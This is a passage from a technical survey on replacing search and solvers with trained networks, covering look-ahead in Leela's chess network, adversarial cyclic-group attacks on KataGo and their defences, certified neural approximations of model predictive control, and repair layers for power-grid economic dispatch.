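*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, although this varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits a newer Leela network's computation into simpler features and traces which ones affect each candidate move. The pathways from features to different moves were largely parallel. This is some evidence that the network compares moves, but not that it runs a tree search that returns to an earlier position to try another move.

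In one example from Lin and colleagues, White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a different capture 35.8 per cent. They traced part of the error to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern.

The view that Leela's network searches internally remains disputed. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply to Jenner and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, argues against it. Outside chess, Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cite both studies as evidence that networks can learn planning circuits that affect their output.

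### Correct moves that the last layer rejects

A network may compute the right continuation but not play the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations after each layer of T82 into a choice of move. In many puzzles, the activations after an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 such puzzles. Information about future moves was still present and still affected the output, though somewhat less. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved.

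In 87 per cent of these positions the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safety too strongly. They changed the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network now failed some that it had solved before.

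This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the change only uncovered solutions the network had already found, because with the change the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The last layer makes the network reject some winning sacrifices, but removing it would make play worse overall. In their tournament, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670.

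The errors could still have come from the training target, since Leela's policy learns to predict search results. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on the puzzles. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits and ranked it first in 99.4 per cent of cases. The network failed to reproduce a correct target, so this loss is part of the amortization gap. Such positions were probably absent from the training games, where a preference for safe moves usually works.

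Adding search at query time recovers these solutions, but it takes more computation than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer. The final layer lowers the probability of the correct move, so the search visits that move less often at first, as with move B in the earlier example. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient.

Much less computation might also catch most of these errors. In 97.0 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose. Evaluating every legal move one step ahead takes about 30 passes instead of one. In the Ruoss tournament, choosing moves this way raised Leela's puzzle accuracy from 88.6 to 95.9 per cent and its rating by 126 points.

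## Go: attacks on strong programs and what search repairs

Leela's chess network rejects some winning sacrifices, but this barely lowers its rating because few ordinary games depend on one. An opponent who could steer every game towards a position that needs one would do far better against it than its rating predicts. Researchers have trained opponents like this for Go, where the best programs are much stronger than any human.

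In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learns from games against itself and chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Its search budget is the number of visits, or simulations, per move, and with one visit it chooses the move using the policy network alone.

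A rating measures a program's average strength against a pool of opponents, while worst-case strength is its result against whichever opponent does best against it. Nobody can compute worst-case strength for a game as large as Go, but a trained opponent gives an upper bound. If one opponent wins 97 per cent of its games against the program, the program's worst-case score is at most 3 per cent.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

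Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When its search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the policy. This requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

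An untrained network loses almost every game to a strong program. Wang and colleagues therefore began training their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. Against the final version, they raised KataGo's search in stages from one visit to 131,072. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

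An earlier adversary used a simpler trick. Under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. KataGo's network, which estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent, passed while such stones were still on the board. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won. It beat the network alone in 99.9 per cent of games, but won only about 15 per cent when KataGo used eight visits, and the trick stopped working at 32. The final position is only two passes away, so even a small search tree reaches it and scores it by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

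### The cyclic group

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary. This adversary sets up a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with stones that connect in a ring, called a cyclic group. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the stones inside it. But its network typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

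The error depends on the ring. In one position, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but left the liberties, the best next moves and which player was ahead unchanged. The evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically. The cause is unconfirmed, but David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information about liberties around the ring, counts the same liberties repeatedly and so judges the group very safe.

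The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet it won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which would be a lead of about 620 points under the Elo formula. No single rating can account for its results against both KataGo and beginners.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs at settings that probably exceed human strength. Its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, which made winning harder. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, adapted better, learning the attack from game records and winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo. Pelrine even won after giving the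 bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

### More search, fewer losses

The table shows how the adversary did as KataGo's search budget grew. KataGo is already stronger than the best humans at about 128 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
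| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so this budget is impractical for most uses.

The decline may also exaggerate the benefit of search. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the policy network alone, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. An earlier adversary won every test game when Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's full search.

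A test on fixed positions avoids this problem. A Go expert on the team took ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. It found a correct move in five with 50,000 visits, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search does repair the error, but repairing most of these cases took up to about 160 times the original budget. The errors that stronger attacks exploit are harder to repair. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

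### Why the error survives search

Each simulation usually ends at a position that the value network scores. If the ring is still on the board, that score is likely to be wrong again. Averaging thousands of simulations cancels errors that vary from position to position, but not an error that all the positions share. The search gets reliable information only when a simulation reaches the capture, or a position close enough to it for the network to score correctly.

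A simplified calculation shows how rarely this may happen. While all moves appear equally good, the selection rule from the chess example distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives each move in a line a probability of one tenth, about one simulation in a million follows a six-move line to its end, and about one in 100 million follows an eight-move line. Finding one capture is also not enough, because KataGo's other replies along the way still look like wins until the search refutes them.

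The adversary learned to exploit this. In sampled games where KataGo used 1,600 visits and lost to an earlier adversary, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In games where it used 10 million visits and lost to the final adversary, the average was 8.4. In the simplified calculation, those two extra moves multiply the required search by 100.

The same dependence affects training, because KataGo learns only from its own searches and games. If it evaluates vulnerable rings as safe, neither side in those games is likely to attack them, so the training data contain few captures that would correct the error.

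### Three defences and new attacks on them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences.

Wu had introduced the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with cyclic groups.

For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo.

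The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information mainly from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If convolution caused the error, the transformer should have avoided it.

The table shows the results of new attacks. The last column gives the computation used to train each attack as a percentage of the computation used to train the defended program. It includes the training of any earlier adversary the attack started from.

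| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic group | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
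| After nine rounds | final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

It was easy to train KataGo to resist known attacks. After Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training, the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack's at 512 visits fell from 91 per cent to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 days of processor time, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo itself, and it beat the new network by forming a larger ring. The networks failed to generalise from one variant to the next,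 although a human who can defend against one cyclic attack can almost certainly defend against all of them.

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. More search weakens both this attack and the separately trained cyclic attack in the table. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about these experiments, suggested that both attacks might work by delaying the collapse beyond what the network can recognise, so that the search rarely explores those lines. Wu replied that the separately trained attack was still a cyclic attack.

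The nine-round defence lowered the program's ordinary playing strength by about 107 Elo points, although the program remained far stronger than humans. The attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training, which limited how many the researchers could try. After some rounds the program seemed robust because the adversary trained against it made little progress, but the final adversary beat those versions too. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, since it may only mean that the attacker's training got stuck.

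The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely explanation for the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer also became more vulnerable to cyclic attacks as it became stronger, as did a convolutional network trained for comparison. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, though they did not test a different training method. (The transformer's relative cost in the table is high because its own training was short and the attack started from the original adversary. The additional attack training took less computation than the transformer's.)

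### Ordinary strength in 2026

KataGo's developer began releasing larger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, so the win rates in the table may not apply to them. More recent evidence comes from a July 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he was still not confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

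Shin needed extra stones to compete through ordinary play, while Pelrine had given an earlier version nine stones and still won with a cyclic attack. The versions and settings differed, so the two results do not show whether the program became more robust. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes a long opening sequence and a fight in the centre of the board, not an attempt to build a ring. The match therefore provides little evidence about whether the 2026 program still misjudges rings.

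### Does a rare error matter?

Cyclic groups are very rare in normal games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. If a cyclic group determined the result of one ordinary game in 10,000, removing the error would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Someone who uses the program to analyse ordinary games could reasonably prefer to forgo the nine-round defence, which lowered its rating by 107 Elo points.

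But how often a ring appears depends on the opponent. One who knows the weakness can try to create a ring in every game, so an error that hardly affects the average result in ordinary games can decide most games against this opponent. A statistical guarantee based on ordinary games would not apply, because the opponent's moves change the distribution of positions. Keeping the network private offers limited protection, since Pelrine learned the attack from games against one program and used it against others.

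The objection is stronger where nobody benefits from finding the error. Electricity users are not normally trying to defeat the network that schedules a power grid's generators, although an unusual day of demand can still expose a large error. But in automated trading, which Wang and colleagues mention as a safety-critical use, other traders may profit from looking for mistakes.

All these attacks relied on training against fixed copies of a program. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but they did not test this defence.

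## Model predictive control: replacing the online solver with a network

Unlike a Go program, whose rare errors matter most when an opponent looks for them, a controller can fail without an opponent. Each action determines the next state, so one slightly wrong action can lead to a state from which no action can recover. Model predictive control (MPC), which engineers use in chemical plants, vehicles and robots, has proofs that rule this out, but they assume that a solver runs at every time step. They no longer apply once a network replaces the solver.

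At each time step, an MPC controller does the following:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model of the system to find the cheapest sequence of N actions that keeps all predicted states and actions within their limits.
3. Apply the first action and discard the rest.
4. Repeat at the next time step.

The number N is the horizon. The robot planners described earlier also replanned as they went, but MPC treats the limits as hard constraints. The controller applies only the first action, so a network can replace the solver by mapping the state directly to that action.

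A one-dimensional example shows how the proofs work. The state x is the deviation from a target at zero. It doubles at every step unless an action u, between −1 and 1, counteracts it:

next x = 2x + u.

The state must stay between −2 and 2, the horizon is three steps, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the squared states.

### Recursive feasibility and stability

A controller is recursively feasible if, whenever a feasible plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next. It is stable if small deviations stay small and the system returns to its target.

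The limits alone guarantee neither property. From x = 1.1, applying u = −1 three times gives 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, which are all allowed. One step later, at 1.2, the same actions give 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, so there is no feasible plan. Any state above 1 eventually violates the limits, because even u = −1 moves it to 2x − 1, which is larger than x.

The usual remedy is to add conditions on the end of the plan. The designer chooses a region around the target, called the terminal set, and a simple rule that keeps the system inside it without breaking a constraint. The plan must end in that region, and its cost includes a terminal cost for the final state. Under the rule, the terminal cost must fall at each step by at least the cost of that step. In the example, the terminal set can run from −0.5 to 0.5, with the rule u = −2x and a terminal cost of x². The solver then has a feasible plan only for states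 between −0.9375 and 0.9375, which excludes 1.1 from the start.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give the standard argument for recursive feasibility, which means that a feasible plan still exists at every later step. From x = 0.9, the best plan applies −1 three times and passes through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, at a cost of 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 1.85. After the first action the state is 0.8, and the two remaining actions still lead to 0.6 and 0.2. Adding one action from the terminal rule then takes the state to 0, which completes a new feasible plan. The same construction works at every later step.

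The extended plan has a cost of 1.04, which is 0.81 less than that of the old plan. The difference is the cost of the state the system has just left. The new optimal plan's cost is no higher than 1.04, so the optimal cost falls at every step by at least the cost of the current state. Since the optimal cost cannot fall below zero, the state must converge to the target.

### Explicit MPC

For some problems, a designer can compute the solver's answer for every state in advance. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad and colleagues (2002) developed an algorithm that does this for linear models with a quadratic cost and limits on states and actions, and showed that the resulting control law is continuous and piecewise linear. In the example, the law is u = 1 below −0.5, u = −2x between −0.5 and 0.5, and u = −1 above 0.5. At query time the controller finds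 the region that contains the current state and evaluates one formula. This is a form of amortization with no gap, and according to a related conference paper, *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, the explicit controller keeps all of MPC's stability and performance properties.

The difficulty is the number of regions. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) explains that each region corresponds to one set of active constraints, the ones that the optimal plan meets exactly. Each planned action can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so two actions per step and a horizon of ten give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, before counting the limits on the states. Many combinations never occur (the three-step example has 7 regions out of a possible 27), but in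 the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the horizon. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) still calls this growth the main challenge of explicit MPC.

The controller has to store all these regions and search them at every step. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that a network can represent any such law exactly if its units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. Two units are enough for the example:

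u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1).

A deep network can also represent many regions with little memory. For two state variables and layers of ten units, each extra layer adds 110 stored numbers and multiplies the guaranteed number of regions by at least 25. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training generally finds only an approximation. For nonlinear models, the control law is usually not piecewise linear, so there may be no exact table to compress.

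### How a small error breaks the guarantees

Suppose a network has learned the example's control law with an error of at most 0.08, which is 4 per cent of the range of actions. At x = 0.93 the right action is −1, but the network outputs −0.92. The next state is 0.94 instead of 0.86. From 0.94, no three-step plan can reach the terminal set, so a single action has broken recursive feasibility. If the network keeps making the same error, the state moves to 0.96, 1.00 and 1.08. Even if an exact solver takes over at 1.08, the state passes the limit of 2 four steps later.

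The average training error barely reflects this, because fewer than 1 per cent of the feasible states are close enough to the edge for an error of 0.08 to make the next state infeasible.

Near the target, the same error does less harm. If the network outputs −2x + 0.08, the state settles at 0.08 instead of converging to the target at zero.

### Tightening the constraints

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, set out a repair that much later work follows:

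1. Choose a bound ε on the difference between the network's action and the solver's.
2. Design an MPC controller that keeps its guarantees even if every action is wrong by up to ε.
3. Solve this MPC problem for many states and train a network on the answers.
4. Check that the network's error stays within ε, and retrain it if the check fails.

In the second step, the designer treats the network's error as a bounded disturbance, like a gust of wind. The designer tightens the solver's constraints so that the real system stays within the original limits despite the disturbance.

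With ε = 0.08, the solver in the example may plan only actions between −0.92 and 0.92. The plan must also leave room for deviations in the state, which double at every step. An error of 0.08 in the first action shifts the state by 0.08 after one step and by 0.32 after three. The terminal rule u = −2x works only for states up to 0.46, so the plan must end within 0.46 − 0.32 = 0.14 of the target. These limits reduce the range of feasible states from ±0.9375 to ±0.8225, but no error of up to 0.08 can take the system out of the smaller range.

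The amount of tightening required depends on the horizon as well as on ε. With a four-step horizon, the shift grows to 0.64, more than the 0.46 available, so this design becomes impossible. Hertneck and colleagues avoided much of this growth by accounting for feedback, which can shrink deviations along the way. Their controller for a simulated chemical reactor, with a horizon of 180 steps, tolerated an error of 0.0051 in an action that ranges from 0 to 2. An older method of tightening would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve in practice.

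### Checking the bound by sampling

One way to check the bound is to run the network from many random starting states. If a fraction p of starting states leads to a failure, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 459, this is just under 1 per cent. Passing all 459 tests therefore gives 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. These counts do not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables.

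Each test must be a complete run from a new random start, because successive states within a run are not independent. In the tests by Hertneck and colleagues, a run passed if the network's action stayed within 0.0051 of the solver's until the system reached the terminal set. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87 per cent passed. They used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one, to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of starting states would pass. This bound is loose when failures are rare. It would need about 26,500 runs without a failure to support that conclusion, whereas an exact binomial calculation would need only 459. Applied to the observed results, the exact calculation puts the failure rate below 0.2 per cent.

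The whole procedure, including solving 1.6 million training examples, took about 500 hours. The network then needed 3 milliseconds per decision and the solver 0.71 seconds, so the network saves time overall only after about 2.5 million decisions. But the solver, as implemented, was too slow to control the reactor, because the reactor's time step was 0.1 seconds.

A sampling guarantee covers only the distribution of starting states used in the tests, and it does not identify the states that fail. The testing procedure can also weaken it. Hertneck and colleagues add more runs if the first set is not conclusive, which gives a poor network extra chances to pass by luck. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, require a network that passes to pass again on a new set of runs. (NMPC is MPC with a nonlinear model.)

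### Checking every state

A deterministic check has to bound the error between the tested states as well. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use Lipschitz constants for this. A function's Lipschitz constant is the maximum change in its output per unit of change in its input. If the solver's law has the constant L₁ and the network has L₂, then

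error at x ≤ largest error on the training states + (L₁ + L₂) · d,

where d is the distance from x to the nearest training state.

In the example, L₁ is 2. If L₂ is also 2 and the training error is at most 0.02, every state must lie within 0.015 of a training state to keep the total error below 0.08. Covering the feasible range takes 55 training states. With the same spacing, four state variables would require 55⁴, or about 9 million, and ten would require about 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

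The bound is also conservative because it assumes the solver's control law and the network may change as fast as possible in opposite directions. For linear MPC, Fabiani and Goulart avoid this by using mixed-integer optimisation to compute the network's exact worst-case error. This is a form of formal verification that uses the network's piecewise linear structure. The computation runs before deployment, so it does not slow the controller.

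### Results from 2026

Alsmeier et al. and Yu et al. tighten the constraints, while Wang et al. correct the network's plans at query time. All the tests were simulations with one action per step. The times are averages from different computers and solvers, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Source and system | State variables | Horizon | Permitted error in the action | Solver | Network |
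|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsmeier and colleagues, reactor | 4 | 10 | 0.05 (10% of the range) | 20.7 ms | 0.59 ms |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, drone moving vertically | 2 | 30 | 3 newtons (5%) | 41.8 ms | 0.52 ms |
| Yu and colleagues, unstable benchmark system | 2 | 5 | 0.00026 (0.0065%) | 2.06 ms | 0.028 ms |
| Wang and colleagues, two connected water tanks | 2 | 10 | no fixed bound | 140 ms | 1.33 ms, including correction |

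Alsmeier and colleagues permitted a large error, which made the network easy to train but required them to tighten the constraints substantially. For the drone, the margin at the end of the horizon reduced the allowed range of altitudes by 31 per cent and of velocities by 37 per cent. For the reactor, covering the feasible region took 6.4 million training states. The network's largest error over 16,000 test decisions was 0.00086, 58 times smaller than the permitted 0.05, and no run violated a constraint.

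The reactor's certificate depends on quantities that Alsmeier and colleagues estimated. They measured how fast the solver's control law changes at 10,000 states and used the result, 3.15, as its Lipschitz constant, but the law could change faster between those states. If the true constant were 10, the guaranteed error would rise to about 0.083, above the permitted 0.05. They also estimated the feasible region on a grid. The theorem further requires each state to have a nearby training state in the same smooth piece of the control law. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

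On the test computer, the solver was already fast enough for the reactor, taking 21 milliseconds of a 30-second time step. Solving 6.4 million training problems at that speed takes about 37 hours, and the network would have to control the reactor for more than six years to save as much time. The drone is a better case for amortization because its time step was 50 milliseconds and the solver took up to 214 milliseconds, while the network never took more than 2.

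Yu and colleagues chose the opposite compromise. They permitted so little error that tightening removed only 95 feasible points from a fine grid of states, but this made the network much harder to train. Even with eight hidden layers of 256 to 556 units and 6 million solved examples, it met the error bound in only 91 per cent of 100,000 test runs. From this, they derived a guarantee for 90.5 per cent of starting states, with 99.999 per cent confidence.

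That figure understates how well the controller works, because a run can exceed the error bound and still be safe. The check also counts errors in all five planned actions, but the controller applies only the first. In a separate test, all 500,000 runs reached the target without breaking a constraint. By the calculation used for the 459 tests, this gives 99 per cent confidence that fewer than one start in 100,000 fails. Testing the outcome directly gave a much stronger result than testing the condition that the proof relies on. In these runs, the controller used the network only outside the terminal set and switched to a simple linear rule inside it.

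Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the whole plan of ten actions for the water tanks. Only 38.56 per cent of its plans satisfied the constraints. They then corrected the plans with up to ten rounds of convex optimisation, each looking for the smallest change that makes the plan feasible under a linear approximation of the model. This raised the share to 99.92 per cent, leaving about five of the 6,372 states without a feasible plan. The network had been trained on the same 6,372 states, so the result does not show how the method performs on new ones. Correction increased the average time from 0.04 to 1.33 milliseconds, but the method was still about 105 times faster than the solver.

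For stability, Wang and colleagues limit the plan's excess cost instead of the error in the action. In the one-dimensional example, following the optimal plan for one step from x = 0.9 lowers the optimal cost by at least 0.81. A feasible plan whose cost exceeds the optimum by up to 0.81 therefore cannot make the optimal cost rise. At x = 0.01, the allowed excess is only 0.0001. A network can rarely be that precise, so the theorem also permits a fixed excess cost, but then guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

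The solver's optimal cost is unknown for most states, so the method bounds it from below by solving easier, convex versions of the problem over small regions of starting states. It bounds the cost of the network's plans from above by sampling 165 states per region. For each region separately, this gives 99 per cent confidence that the upper bound holds for at least 95 per cent of that region's states. Wang and colleagues point out that this probabilistic bound does not by itself prove stability. The proof needs the bound to hold at every state, since the system could pass through the exceptions.

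They also describe an alternative from earlier work that checks each plan as it arrives. The controller keeps the rest of its previous plan as a backup and uses it if the new plan fails the check. This preserves the guarantees without a bound on the network's error, but the controller needs a feasible plan to start from, and finding one may require the original solver.

### When the plant differs from the model

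All these proofs apply to a model of the plant, the physical system under control. Hertneck et al., Yu et al. and Wang et al. assume that the model is exact. Yu et al. also assume that the controller can measure the state instantly and without error.

Alsmeier and colleagues allow for some mismatch between the plant and the model by including a second disturbance in the design. For the reactor, this disturbance can change the four concentrations by a combined distance of up to 0.001 moles per litre at each step. The network's permitted error can change them by up to 0.0025, which is about 70 per cent of the total margin. A more accurate network would leave more of the margin for mismatch. The figure of 0.001 is an assumption of the simulation, and for a real reactor it would have to come from measurements.

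In the one-dimensional example, suppose the deviation grows by a factor of 2.2 at each step instead of 2. At x = 0.82, the tightened controller plans the action −0.92. Even if the network reproduces this action perfectly, the next state is 0.884. With the larger factor, no action can stop a state above 0.833 from growing, so the system can no longer recover. Neither 4.6 million failure-free simulations nor a proof covering every state would reveal the problem if they assumed a factor of 2.

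An exact solver with the same model would fail in the same way. Engineers who discover the mismatch can correct the solver's model at once, but they must retrain the network and recheck it before its guarantee applies again.

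## Power grids: predicted dispatch with a certificate for each answer

The guarantees for model predictive control required engineers to bound the network's error over all states before using the controller. For some problems, it takes less work to bound the error of each answer as the network produces it. Power-grid scheduling suits this approach because its central problem is linear.

Economic dispatch means deciding how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. The context is the demand at each bus (a point where generators, consumers or lines connect), and the answer is an output for each generator. Total generation must equal total demand, and each generator must stay within its limits. Each line also has a capacity, which US operators treat as a soft limit. A dispatch may exceed it, but the model then adds a large penalty to the cost. Some versions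 also require spare capacity, called reserves, in case a generator fails.

In the standard simplified model, the flow on each line is a fixed weighted sum of the power entering and leaving the grid at the buses. If the generators' costs are also linear, the problem is a linear program, which a solver can solve exactly.

### Why operators solve so many similar instances

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports that US operators run economic dispatch every five minutes. A single solve fits easily into that time. On a test grid with 30,000 buses, the commercial solver Gurobi averaged 4.7 seconds.

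The heavy workload comes from simulation. To estimate the risk of an overloaded line tomorrow, an operator simulates many possible versions of the day's demand and renewable generation, each requiring 288 dispatches. Van Hentenryck puts the time for one simulated day at about 15 minutes with a solver and 5 seconds with a neural network. A thousand simulated days, run one after another, would take 250 hours with the solver and 83 minutes with the neural network. Amortization suits this workload because the generators and lines change slowly, so the instances differ mainly in demand.

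Some versions of the problem take too long to solve even once every five minutes. When the dispatch also had to allow for the failure of any single generator or line, a specialised solver took 2.7 hours on average for a grid with 6,515 buses, and 26 hours for the hardest test instance. That version contains yes-or-no variables, so it is not a linear program.

### Repair layers

A neural network can easily keep each generator within its limits, but its outputs will almost never add up exactly to the demand. Van Hentenryck reports that in tests on six grids, a plain network did not balance supply and demand in any test instance. A repair layer, which is a fixed calculation applied after the network, turns its output into a feasible answer.

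Suppose generator A costs $20 per megawatt-hour, generator B costs $50, each can produce up to 100 megawatts, and demand is 150. The cheapest dispatch runs A at 100 and B at 50, which costs $4,500 per hour. If a network predicts 90 for A and 50 for B, the total is 10 megawatts short, and the generators have 60 megawatts of spare capacity between them. The repair layer moves each generator 10/60 of the way to its maximum, which raises A to 91.7 and B to 58.3 and meets the demand. When the prediction is too high, the layer moves each generator towards its minimum in the same way. A second layer shifts output between generators to restore any missing reserves.

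The repaired dispatch is feasible, but it costs $4,750, which is 5.6 per cent more than the optimum. Training can reduce this excess cost because the repair formula is differentiable almost everywhere. Objective-based training minimises the cost after repair, so the network learns predictions that become cheap dispatches once repaired.

The table compares three networks trained this way. DC3, an earlier method, takes a fixed number of gradient steps to reduce violations, so some may remain. The mean gaps include penalties for any remaining violations.

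| Buses | Mean gap, plain network | Mean gap, DC3 | Mean gap, repair layers | DC3 answers that balance supply and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45.6% | 2.80% | 0.78% | 100% |
| 1,354 | 64.7% | 2.61% | 0.68% | 39% |
| 6,470 | 55.2% | 3.04% | 1.68% | 5% |
| 9,241 | 44.7% | 0.93% | 0.29% | 25% |
| 13,659 | 61.3% | 0.91% | 0.19% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 93.9% | 0.71% | 0.33% | 62% |

Small violations can matter a great deal in a risk assessment. In one simulated day, methods without full repair repeatedly reported supply-demand imbalances, while the exact solver and the network with repair layers found none.

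Training the network for the largest grid took 53 minutes, and using it instead of the solver saves that much time after about 670 dispatches. Training by regression on solved examples would have required another 66 hours to solve the 50,000 instances in the dataset.

### A low average and a high worst case

A model with a mean gap of 0.3 per cent can still have a much larger gap on its worst instance. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) summarises earlier results as average gaps under 1 per cent and worst cases that can exceed 100 per cent. It takes these results from *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which searched for the demand that makes a dispatch network lose the most money.

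The search covered a continuous range of demands. In the widest range, demand across the whole grid could vary by 20 per cent in either direction, and demand at each bus by a further 5 points. For any given demand, the loss is the cost of the network's dispatch minus the optimal cost, so a direct search would have to solve a dispatch problem for every demand it considered. Chen and colleagues avoided this by searching over demands and alternative feasible dispatches together, maximising the cost of the network's dispatch minus the cost of the alternative. A cheaper alternative makes this difference larger, so at the maximum the alternative must be the optimal dispatch.

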